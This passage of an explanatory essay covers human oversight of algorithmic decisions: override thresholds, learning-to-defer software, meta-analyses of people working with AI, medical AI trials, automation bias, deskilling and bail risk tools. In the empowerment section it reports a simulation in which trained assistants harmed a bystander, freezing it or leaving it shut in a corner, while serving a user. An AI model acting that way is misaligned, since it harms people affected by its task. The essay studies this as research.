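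The net figure also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A cautious reviewer who corrected 20 errors and introduced none would reach the same 870 as the one who corrected 60 and introduced 40, but the second reviewer replaced correct decisions with wrong ones for 40 people.

### The cost threshold and who sets it

The two kinds of error are seldom equally bad. Let c1 be the cost of reversing a right recommendation, c2 the cost of leaving a wrong one in place, and p the probability that the machine is wrong in this case. Reversing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, and leaving the recommendation alone has an expected cost of p × c2. Reversing is better when

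p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

With equal costs, the threshold is one half, as before. Suppose instead that the tool refuses our claimant any help, and the official thinks that leaving a disabled person without care is four times as bad as paying somebody who doesn't qualify. Then c1 is 1 and c2 is 4, so she should reverse the refusal if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong. If the tool had approved the claim, c1 would be 4 and c2 would be 1, and she would need to be more than 80% sure of an error. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) derives a threshold of the same form for a manager who weighs the cost of hiring a bad worker against the cost of turning away a good one.

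Data can improve the estimate of p but can't determine c1 and c2. Take a defendant with a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. Someone who thinks wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad will release him, because the threshold for detention is 50%. If they think wrongful release is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20% and they will detain him. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about convictions, but a court that applied his ratio to bail would detain only defendants whose risk exceeded about 91%. The forecast is the same in all three examples, so whoever sets c1 and c2 partly decides every defendant's case in advance.

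The bail tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, makes recommendations using a fixed formula that combines a defendant's risk scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misconduct (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Whether the judge or the tool decides better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. If an unnecessary demand for cash bail is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a court date, the data show that the judge alone did better. When the risk is a new violent crime instead, the threshold is 0.35. Below these ratios, the data do not settle which did better.

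An agency that grades its reviewers on accuracy can mistake a disagreement about how serious each kind of error is for incompetence. Suppose the official reverses ten refusals, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. On average, seven of her reversals will be errors, whereas letting the refusals stand would have produced three. But if she considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful approval, she was right by her own weighting to reverse all ten. That doesn't settle whose weighting should apply. If the agency's weighting comes from a law that Parliament debated, an official who substitutes her own takes some power away from the public.

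### When confidence is not enough

Real reviewers override selectively. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline followed a scoring tool less often when it displayed an incorrect score. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites several other studies in which people typically misjudged when to depart from an algorithm.

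People who override a machine only when they are confident can still be wrong more often than right, because confidence that is accurate overall can be inaccurate in the cases where they disagree with the machine. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of qualifying, and 80 of them do qualify. The machine would accept 70 and refuse 30, including all 20 who don't qualify. If the reviewer overrides those 30 refusals because she is 80% sure, she will be right about 10 people and wrong about 20. Her estimate was accurate for the whole group, but only a third of the applicants she and the machine disagreed about qualified.

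Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn two forecasts into a yes or a no. Both forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. They prove that unless a rule nearly always follows the same forecaster, it will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. However, a calibrated reviewer who overrides the machine only when completely certain can't do harm, so people can safely correct obvious mistakes, such as a background check that has matched the wrong Catherine Taylor. The theorem describes the worst case, and a given rule may still work well in a given office. Checking that it does requires a record of how the person and the machine each performed on the same cases.

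### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, software learns from such a record which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. Older systems passed a case to a person whenever the model's confidence was low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that this is the best policy only if the person's expected error is the same on every case. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

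For each case, let r be 0 if the machine decides and 1 if a person does. Training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × [person wrong],

where each bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Only the errors of whoever actually decides count towards the total. A count that jumps between 0 and 1 is hard to train on, so Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, devised a smoother substitute that leads to the same best rule when there is enough data. For each new case, the rule is:

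1. Estimate the chance that the machine's likeliest answer is right.
2. Estimate the chance that the person would be right about this case.
3. Pass the case on if the person's chance is at least as high as the machine's.

The software therefore diagnoses an unpigmented mole itself at 65% confidence if the doctor would be right only 55% of the time. It refers a rash to the doctor, even at 90% confidence, if the doctor would be right 95% of the time. When some errors do more harm than others, the software compares expected harm rather than the chance of being right.

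Researchers have mostly used simulated experts to test learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case or passes it to a person. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Standard learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. A version with a third option, passing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output, reached 97.5% while sending about 38% of cases to a person.

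That is a large gain, though the researchers had to merge several radiologists' readings into one composite reader. A version given only the disease in question did as well as versions given more information. A short list of which diseases to send to the AI and which to radiologists may therefore provide much of the benefit. On two larger datasets, the standard method did beat both the AI and the radiologists, but there the researchers simulated the AI's answers.

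In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) address expert fatigue. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose success at clearing healthy scans fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their software tracks an expert's accuracy over a session and sends them fewer cases when it drops. This raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% on an image-sorting task with a simulated expert, modelled on a real annotator whose accuracy fell sharply. Replaying that annotator's actual answers gave a similar gain.

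Learning to defer moves power away from the person who decides, because the software determines which cases she sees, whereas a reviewer with a veto chooses when to step in. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues more generally that whoever controls which options reach a decision-maker can shape the decision without holding the final say. Mou and colleagues want experts to remain able to override the software, and they warn that employers could use the record of an expert's mistakes to monitor staff. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) instead have a person make a first judgement on every case, and the software offers advice only when the advice is likely to improve that judgement.

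### Measuring power in bits

Unlike these calculations, which concern whether decisions are right, *empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They defined it as the maximum mutual information between someone's actions and a later state of the world. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

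Suppose our claimant can send the agency one of four requests: more help by day, more help at night, equipment, or no change. If each leads to a different plan, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a new tool gives the same standard plan to everyone who asks for any change, she can get only that plan or no change, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the tool ignores requests, she has 0 bits. She would also have 0 bits if the agency chose among the four plans by lottery, since all four would still be possible but nothing she did would affect which one she got.

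Empowerment is a maximum, so it can exceed the mutual information between her actual choices and the results. With the standard-plan tool, she reaches 1 bit only if she asks for no change half the time. If she makes each of the four requests equally often, the mutual information is about 0.81 bits. The gap can be wider for officials. One who may approve or reject an award has 1 bit of empowerment, but if she approves everything, the mutual information is 0. In a nominal review, empowerment, which measures the power she has, can therefore be 1 bit while the mutual information, which measures the power she uses, stays close to 0.

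In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use the plain empowerment figure to study people whom an assistant isn't trying to help. In their simulation, an assistant moves boxes around a small grid for a user, while a bystander tries to reach its own targets. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment in each case with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random.

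Trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on their abilities and objectives. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three moves. The rate was 96% for those trained to pursue the user's goal and 27% for those trained to increase the user's empowerment. Assistants also did harm without freezing the bystander. One stayed on the bystander's target, and another left the bystander shut in a corner because letting it out wouldn't have helped the user.

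A benefits agency has the same structure, with the official as the user and the claimant as the bystander. Software that clears the official's queue by closing every claim with a missing document gives the official more freedom and the claimant less, even though nobody designed it to hurt the claimant.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They chose to weight the two people equally and acknowledge that the data don't determine whom to favour. Their simulated people follow fixed rules, whereas real people would adapt.

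Measuring influence in bits ignores how much each choice matters. A claimant who can choose among four typefaces for her decision letter has 2 bits of influence, while one who can choose only between accepting a refusal and having it reversed has 1.

### Dignity, legitimacy and skill

The override count and the deferral objective both need a right answer to compare decisions with. No such answer exists for our claimant's budget, so a developer would probably use past officials' awards instead. "Machine error" would then mean disagreement with those officials, and nobody could use the model to show that they had been too harsh.

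When a decision has a right answer, the formulas don't measure how it was reached. A court whose judges consider each defendant gets the same score as one whose software issues identical rulings, though Susienka would say that only the first treats defendants with respect. A modeller could add a penalty for each case that no person considered, but would then have to decide how many wrongful detentions that respect is worth, and Susienka would presumably reject the exchange. The formulas omit legitimacy for a similar reason. A 20% threshold produces the same results whether a legislature debated it or a contractor set it, but the public loses its say if the contractor set it.

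The models also leave out deskilling. Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as fixed. Mou and colleagues let accuracy vary over a session, but not because software has taken over some of the work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* points to evidence that automating part of a job can deskill workers and make the rest of the job harder.

Suppose software assigns each claim to whichever is more likely to decide it correctly, itself or an official. The official is right about 90% of complex claims and the software about 88%, so she decides those. The software decides all the simple claims, on which she used to practise. If her accuracy on complex claims then slips to 85%, the software will take those too, and she will get no practice at all. The agency will have lost its expert even though every claim went to the more accurate decision-maker.

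The agency could still send her 200 complex claims a year. If she decides 85% of them correctly and the software would decide 88% correctly, that would mean about six more wrong decisions a year, affecting claimants who happened to be sent to her. But the agency would keep someone who might notice when the software goes wrong. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals for a different reason: software that rarely passes cases to an expert cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

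## Experiments on people deciding with AI

The override calculations mostly used hypothetical reviewers. Researchers have also measured how real people perform the same kind of task with and without AI, in enough experiments to pool the results.

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that a person with AI performs better than either one alone. A hospital that will keep its doctors anyway needs only augmentation to justify buying a tool. If it is asking whether the doctors should still make the decision, it also needs to know whether there is synergy.

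### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

The measure is Hedges' g, which puts accuracy on X-rays and marks for essays on one scale:

g = J × (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

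The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for bias, since small experiments tend to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points, which would lift an average person above about 70% of people working alone if scores follow a bell curve. A g of −0.35 is a shortfall of 3.5 points.

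The shortfall is based on 171 results from 54 experiments, which is much less evidence than the 451 experiments behind the gain. Most of the researchers never tested the AI alone, so they couldn't tell whether it would have done better without the people. The comparison is also a little harsh, because nobody knows for certain whether the people or the AI will do better until the experiment is over.

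The best available evidence about keeping people in the loop comes from an analysis that AI agents carried out with little human oversight. The agents followed citations from paper to paper, screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that looked relevant, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. They will repeat this on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new experiments appear. Vaccaro and two colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check because the checks were small and not independent. An auditing agent built on another company's model rechecked its own samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

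Results varied widely between experiments. The I² statistic estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than luck in who took part. It was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy, so neither average is much of a guide to a particular office or hospital. Dropping eight outlying experiments shrank the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20 but did not eliminate it. Smaller experiments also showed larger gains from AI than bigger ones did. This can happen when small studies are published only if their results are favorable, though another test showed no sign of missing studies.

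*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found this pattern. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Hardly any of those experiments appear in the new analysis, so the new analysis is a real replication.

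The older analysis also suggests when adding a person helps. The person and AI together beat either alone if the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team got both results with the same set-up. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the corresponding figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

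Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust a machine on it. In the 2026 analysis, however, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. The bird result may therefore overstate how much experts gain from today's tools.

In the new analysis, people and AI got better results when they handled different parts of a task, on both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). A benefits agency might do this by having software collect the records while an official settles the amount. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed. The researchers tested many features without adjusting for how many they tried, so a p of 0.031 is weak evidence. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

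AI assistance also improved people's scores more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), although explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Explanations could raise scores by helping people notice wrong answers or, if the AI is usually right, just by persuading them to accept its answers more often. People would become a better check on the AI only if explanations helped them notice its errors.

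### Screening with fewer readers, or none

Mammography has the strongest evidence that a hospital can hand part of a decision to AI without harming patients. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that arrangement or to one in which AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

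*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors using AI, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared rates of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These can be cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This was enough to rule out a rise of more than 20%, as the researchers had aimed to do, but not to show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and radiologists correctly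 cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers were worth finding, because they were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious, since none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

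MASAI supports reducing people's role but not removing them. A radiologist still read every scan, and no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist added anything. A little decision-making power shifted to the software, since its score determined which women got a second reader. This looks like a good trade for the women. The radiologists were spared some tiring work but got less practice reading scans.

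In a trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez describes, a system screened for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, with no specialist checking its results during the visit. It detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the trial's targets for the US regulator. Those targets were fixed, so meeting them doesn't mean the system beat an eye doctor. At these rates, about 13 in every 100 people with the disease would get a wrong all-clear, with no specialist there to catch it. The system might be a loss for a patient who would otherwise have seen a good specialist, but it is plainly a gain for one who would otherwise not have been screened.

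### Doctors with a chatbot, and chatbots without a doctor

In the best-known experiment on doctors and chatbots, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors six written cases and randomly assigned them to use either their normal reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model from 2023. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the doctors' reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the plausible range for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

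The doctors had access to an AI that far outscored them but gained almost nothing from it. Goh's team suggested that the doctors had asked poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

Doctors benefited more from AI in later trials. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two of these trials alongside the original trial.

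| Task | Doctors and AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases | 50 doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing patients in five written cases | 92 doctors, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases | 20 doctors, Google's PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The doctors gained 7.3 points in each of the later trials. They nearly matched the AI on managing patients but didn't beat it in any of the three trials. The later trials are newer only by publication date, because PaLM 2 is also a 2023 model.

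How the advice reaches the doctor may matter a good deal. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, had 50 doctors watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer four questions and then reconsider each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Much of the gain came on a question about where to send the patient, which only 12% had answered correctly before the advice. For that question, the doctors read a prepared GPT-4 answer, so they didn't need to know what to ask. But the study used a single case, and no group of doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering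 alone.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a tool that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses in real time. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the tool and 62.3% without it. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic, so the gain there would probably be smaller. One of the researchers has a tie to the company that makes the tool.

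Researchers have mostly compared newer models with doctors rather than testing how doctors perform when using them. Only three of the eight studies in the *Nature Medicine* list report a score for doctors using AI. In one of the other five, OpenAI's o1 model scored 89% on managing patients, while doctors scored 34%. When asked for a second opinion on 76 real emergency cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for doctors.

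Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO has the same gap. The company published it in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the results. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

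The doctors worked individually, with reference materials but without MAI-DxO. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the comparison also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle complex cases. Most of the advantage came from the underlying model, since OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the complex cases with just a short prompt.

These gaps are very large, and a handicap in the test conditions is unlikely to explain all of them. A patient who had to choose between an unaided generalist and the system would have good reason to choose the system for a diagnosis that somebody can later confirm. But hospitals will more often give the generalist the system to use. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, those doctors will do better than they do now but worse than the system alone. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston, but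 that study will also compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions.

### When the advice is wrong

A high average score can hide what happens to the patients whose cases the machine gets wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

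| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a clear case of automation bias, although real products make far fewer errors and no patient's care depended on these readings. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, an inexperienced reader gets about 62% of ratings right overall. If only 3% were wrong and the reader trusted them just as much, the reader would get about 78% right, but four out of five patients with a wrong suggestion would still get a wrong rating.

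Better AI might make people check less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

People also miss things when an AI fails to flag them. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, and ten readers is a small group. Still, the result suggests that a reader can take the absence of a prompt to mean that there is no cancer.

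Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with a chatbot's advice. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

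Not all of this is due to AI. Identical wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether experimenters attributed it to AI or to a human expert. Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as AI without seeing its advice. In the study of spoken consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, when the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance.

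People also often rely too little on AI. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions because they gave the predictions too little weight. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the software could therefore protect some patients from its mistakes while leading staff to disregard correct answers that would have helped others.

### Practice and the ability to check

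AI can help doctors during a colonoscopy by marking possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the AI, compared with 40.4% when they didn't. Another randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI into routine use with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors who use AI.

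The drop suggests that the doctors had come to rely on the software to notice things for them, but this was a before-and-after comparison in which patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. Critics, whose objections Margondai and colleagues summarise, pointed out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although we would expect them to if the doctors had become worse. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence is too weak to base a policy on.

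Older tools have had mixed effects on their users' skills. Airline pilots who fly with automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills they would need if the automation failed. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies suggest that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. AI could have a different effect because it does the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

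If the deskilling is real, it creates a dilemma for any institution whose AI outperforms its staff. Suppose a hospital's software reads scans better than its radiologists. If the hospital lets them overrule the software freely, the pooled experiments suggest that accuracy will fall, which will harm some patients. If it stops using radiologists to read scans, they lose the practice that might let them notice when a new scanner or a software update makes the AI worse. If it keeps them to monitor the software, it gives them work that people do badly, because attention fades when a system rarely fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*.

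The dilemma is less severe where an institution can separate practising from deciding. Radiologists could keep reading old scans whose outcomes are known, without AI, while the AI handles today's patients. Nobody's care would suffer, and the hospital would learn how good its staff still are. Margondai and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. That would take little effort and would quickly reveal when human review is only nominal, provided that someone removed the planted errors before they reached a patient. Separating practice from decisions is harder in colonoscopy, where practising without AI usually means examining a real patient without it.

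Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial tool that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so even a very skilled doctor couldn't have worked out the overall error rate. This supports Huq's preference for auditing systems over correcting single cases. But an audit also needs people who can recognise sepsis without an alert, and they need opportunities to learn how.

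### What a score leaves out

To score an experiment, someone has to choose what counts as a right answer. Sánchez describes a widely used kind of American software that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for illness. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software missed many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated a version based on illness, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

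The software was good at predicting costs. An experiment that judged decisions against costs would have counted a doctor's override as a mistake even when it helped a sick Black patient, and the obvious conclusion would have been that doctors should override the software less. If the target is wrong, a more accurate experiment only gives stronger support to the wrong policy.

That case at least had a better target available. Our claimant's budget has no agreed right answer, so an experimenter would have to score officials against an expert panel's awards, and a high score would show only that the officials agreed with the panel.

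Participants in these experiments are also mostly not held responsible for their decisions. A radiologist in the study with planted suggestions could accept a wrong rating without consequences. Sánchez points out that in practice, a doctor may be liable both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice. That pressure might make people check more carefully, or it might make them follow the machine because that is easier to defend. Judges face similar pressure when they see a risk score, which is one reason to look at real court records as well as experiments.

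Experimenters also decide in advance who makes the final decision, and in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis it was the person. Participants don't usually have to explain to a supervisor in writing each time they disagree with the software. Findings about when people choose to override AI therefore don't transfer well to workplaces that discourage overriding, and not at all to those that forbid it, as the new NDIS planning model does.

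The person being decided about has even less of a part in these experiments, because a mammogram or a written case can't add a fact missing from the file, ask for reasons or appeal. Most of the tasks are also too short to show how relying on a tool for years affects people, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish effects on learning or keeping a skill. An agency could adopt a tool that brings its officials closer to the panel's answers and stop interviewing claimants at the same time. The officials' scores might well go up, but our claimant would have lost her chance to explain that the assessor had come in a good week.

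## Evidence from bail courts

In bail courts, unlike in most of the experiments, judges are accountable for their decisions and the outcomes can be checked later. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. The judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or commit a crime in the meantime, not whether the defendant is guilty. The decision matters a great deal to the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

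### What the judge sees

A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest if released. Kentucky's version, used from 2011 to 2013, was based on twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2, and having no verified means of support added 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges saw only the category, so a defendant with 13 points who lost his job could move from moderate to high risk without the judge knowing he had been one point below the cutoff.

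Most of the tools courts use to predict crime are simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that courts rarely use modern machine learning for this purpose. The usual pretrial tools still predict better than chance. Given one defendant who goes on to misbehave and one who doesn't, they give the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

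Judges often see much more than a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a report on each defendant. The report gave two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and facts that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's race, address and exact charges. In one example, the tool recommended releasing a homeless defendant with in-person reporting to an officer. A court officer recommended detention instead, citing signs of mental illness and a threat to other people.

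The judges generally made up their minds from this report before they spoke to the defendant, who then appeared by video from the jail. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes.

### The outcomes nobody observes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them misbehave. A tool would also have released 80, including ten whom the judge kept in jail. Researchers can't simply count the tool's mistakes, because they don't know whether those ten would have misbehaved. They call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe.

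The judge may have jailed the ten because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If so, they were probably riskier than released defendants with the same scores, and we can't assume the two groups would have behaved alike.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to get round this. Which judge a defendant faced depended on who was on shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. The researchers then compared each judge with the tool in three steps:

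1. They took the judge's release rate, say 80%, and found the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. The tool would have released these people if it had been exactly as lenient as the judge.
2. They estimated how many of that group would have misbehaved if all of them had gone free. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records come close to the answer. The researchers plotted all the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates and extended the line to full release.
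3. They subtracted this estimate from the misconduct rate among the people the judge really did release. A positive result means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

The method separates skill from leniency, so a judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskiest but wants to release more people gets a result of zero. It also makes the two kinds of error rise and fall together. If the number of releases is fixed, every extra released person who misbehaves means one more person in jail who would have behaved.

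### Sixty-two judges and one tool

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, though the uncertainty range runs from about 40% to nearly all judges.

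Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. This implies that the jailed defendants would have misbehaved less often than the released ones, at a rate of about 9%. That rate is very rough, because changing the 14.7% estimate by one percentage point changes the rate by about six points.

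The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. This weakens the defence that the judges cared most about violent crime and were willing to accept some missed court dates.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, and their decisions also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. They didn't override less often than their colleagues, and they used the facts in the score in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used everything else:

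- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people with serious warning signs.
- The weaker judges set money bail more often. The stronger ones more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
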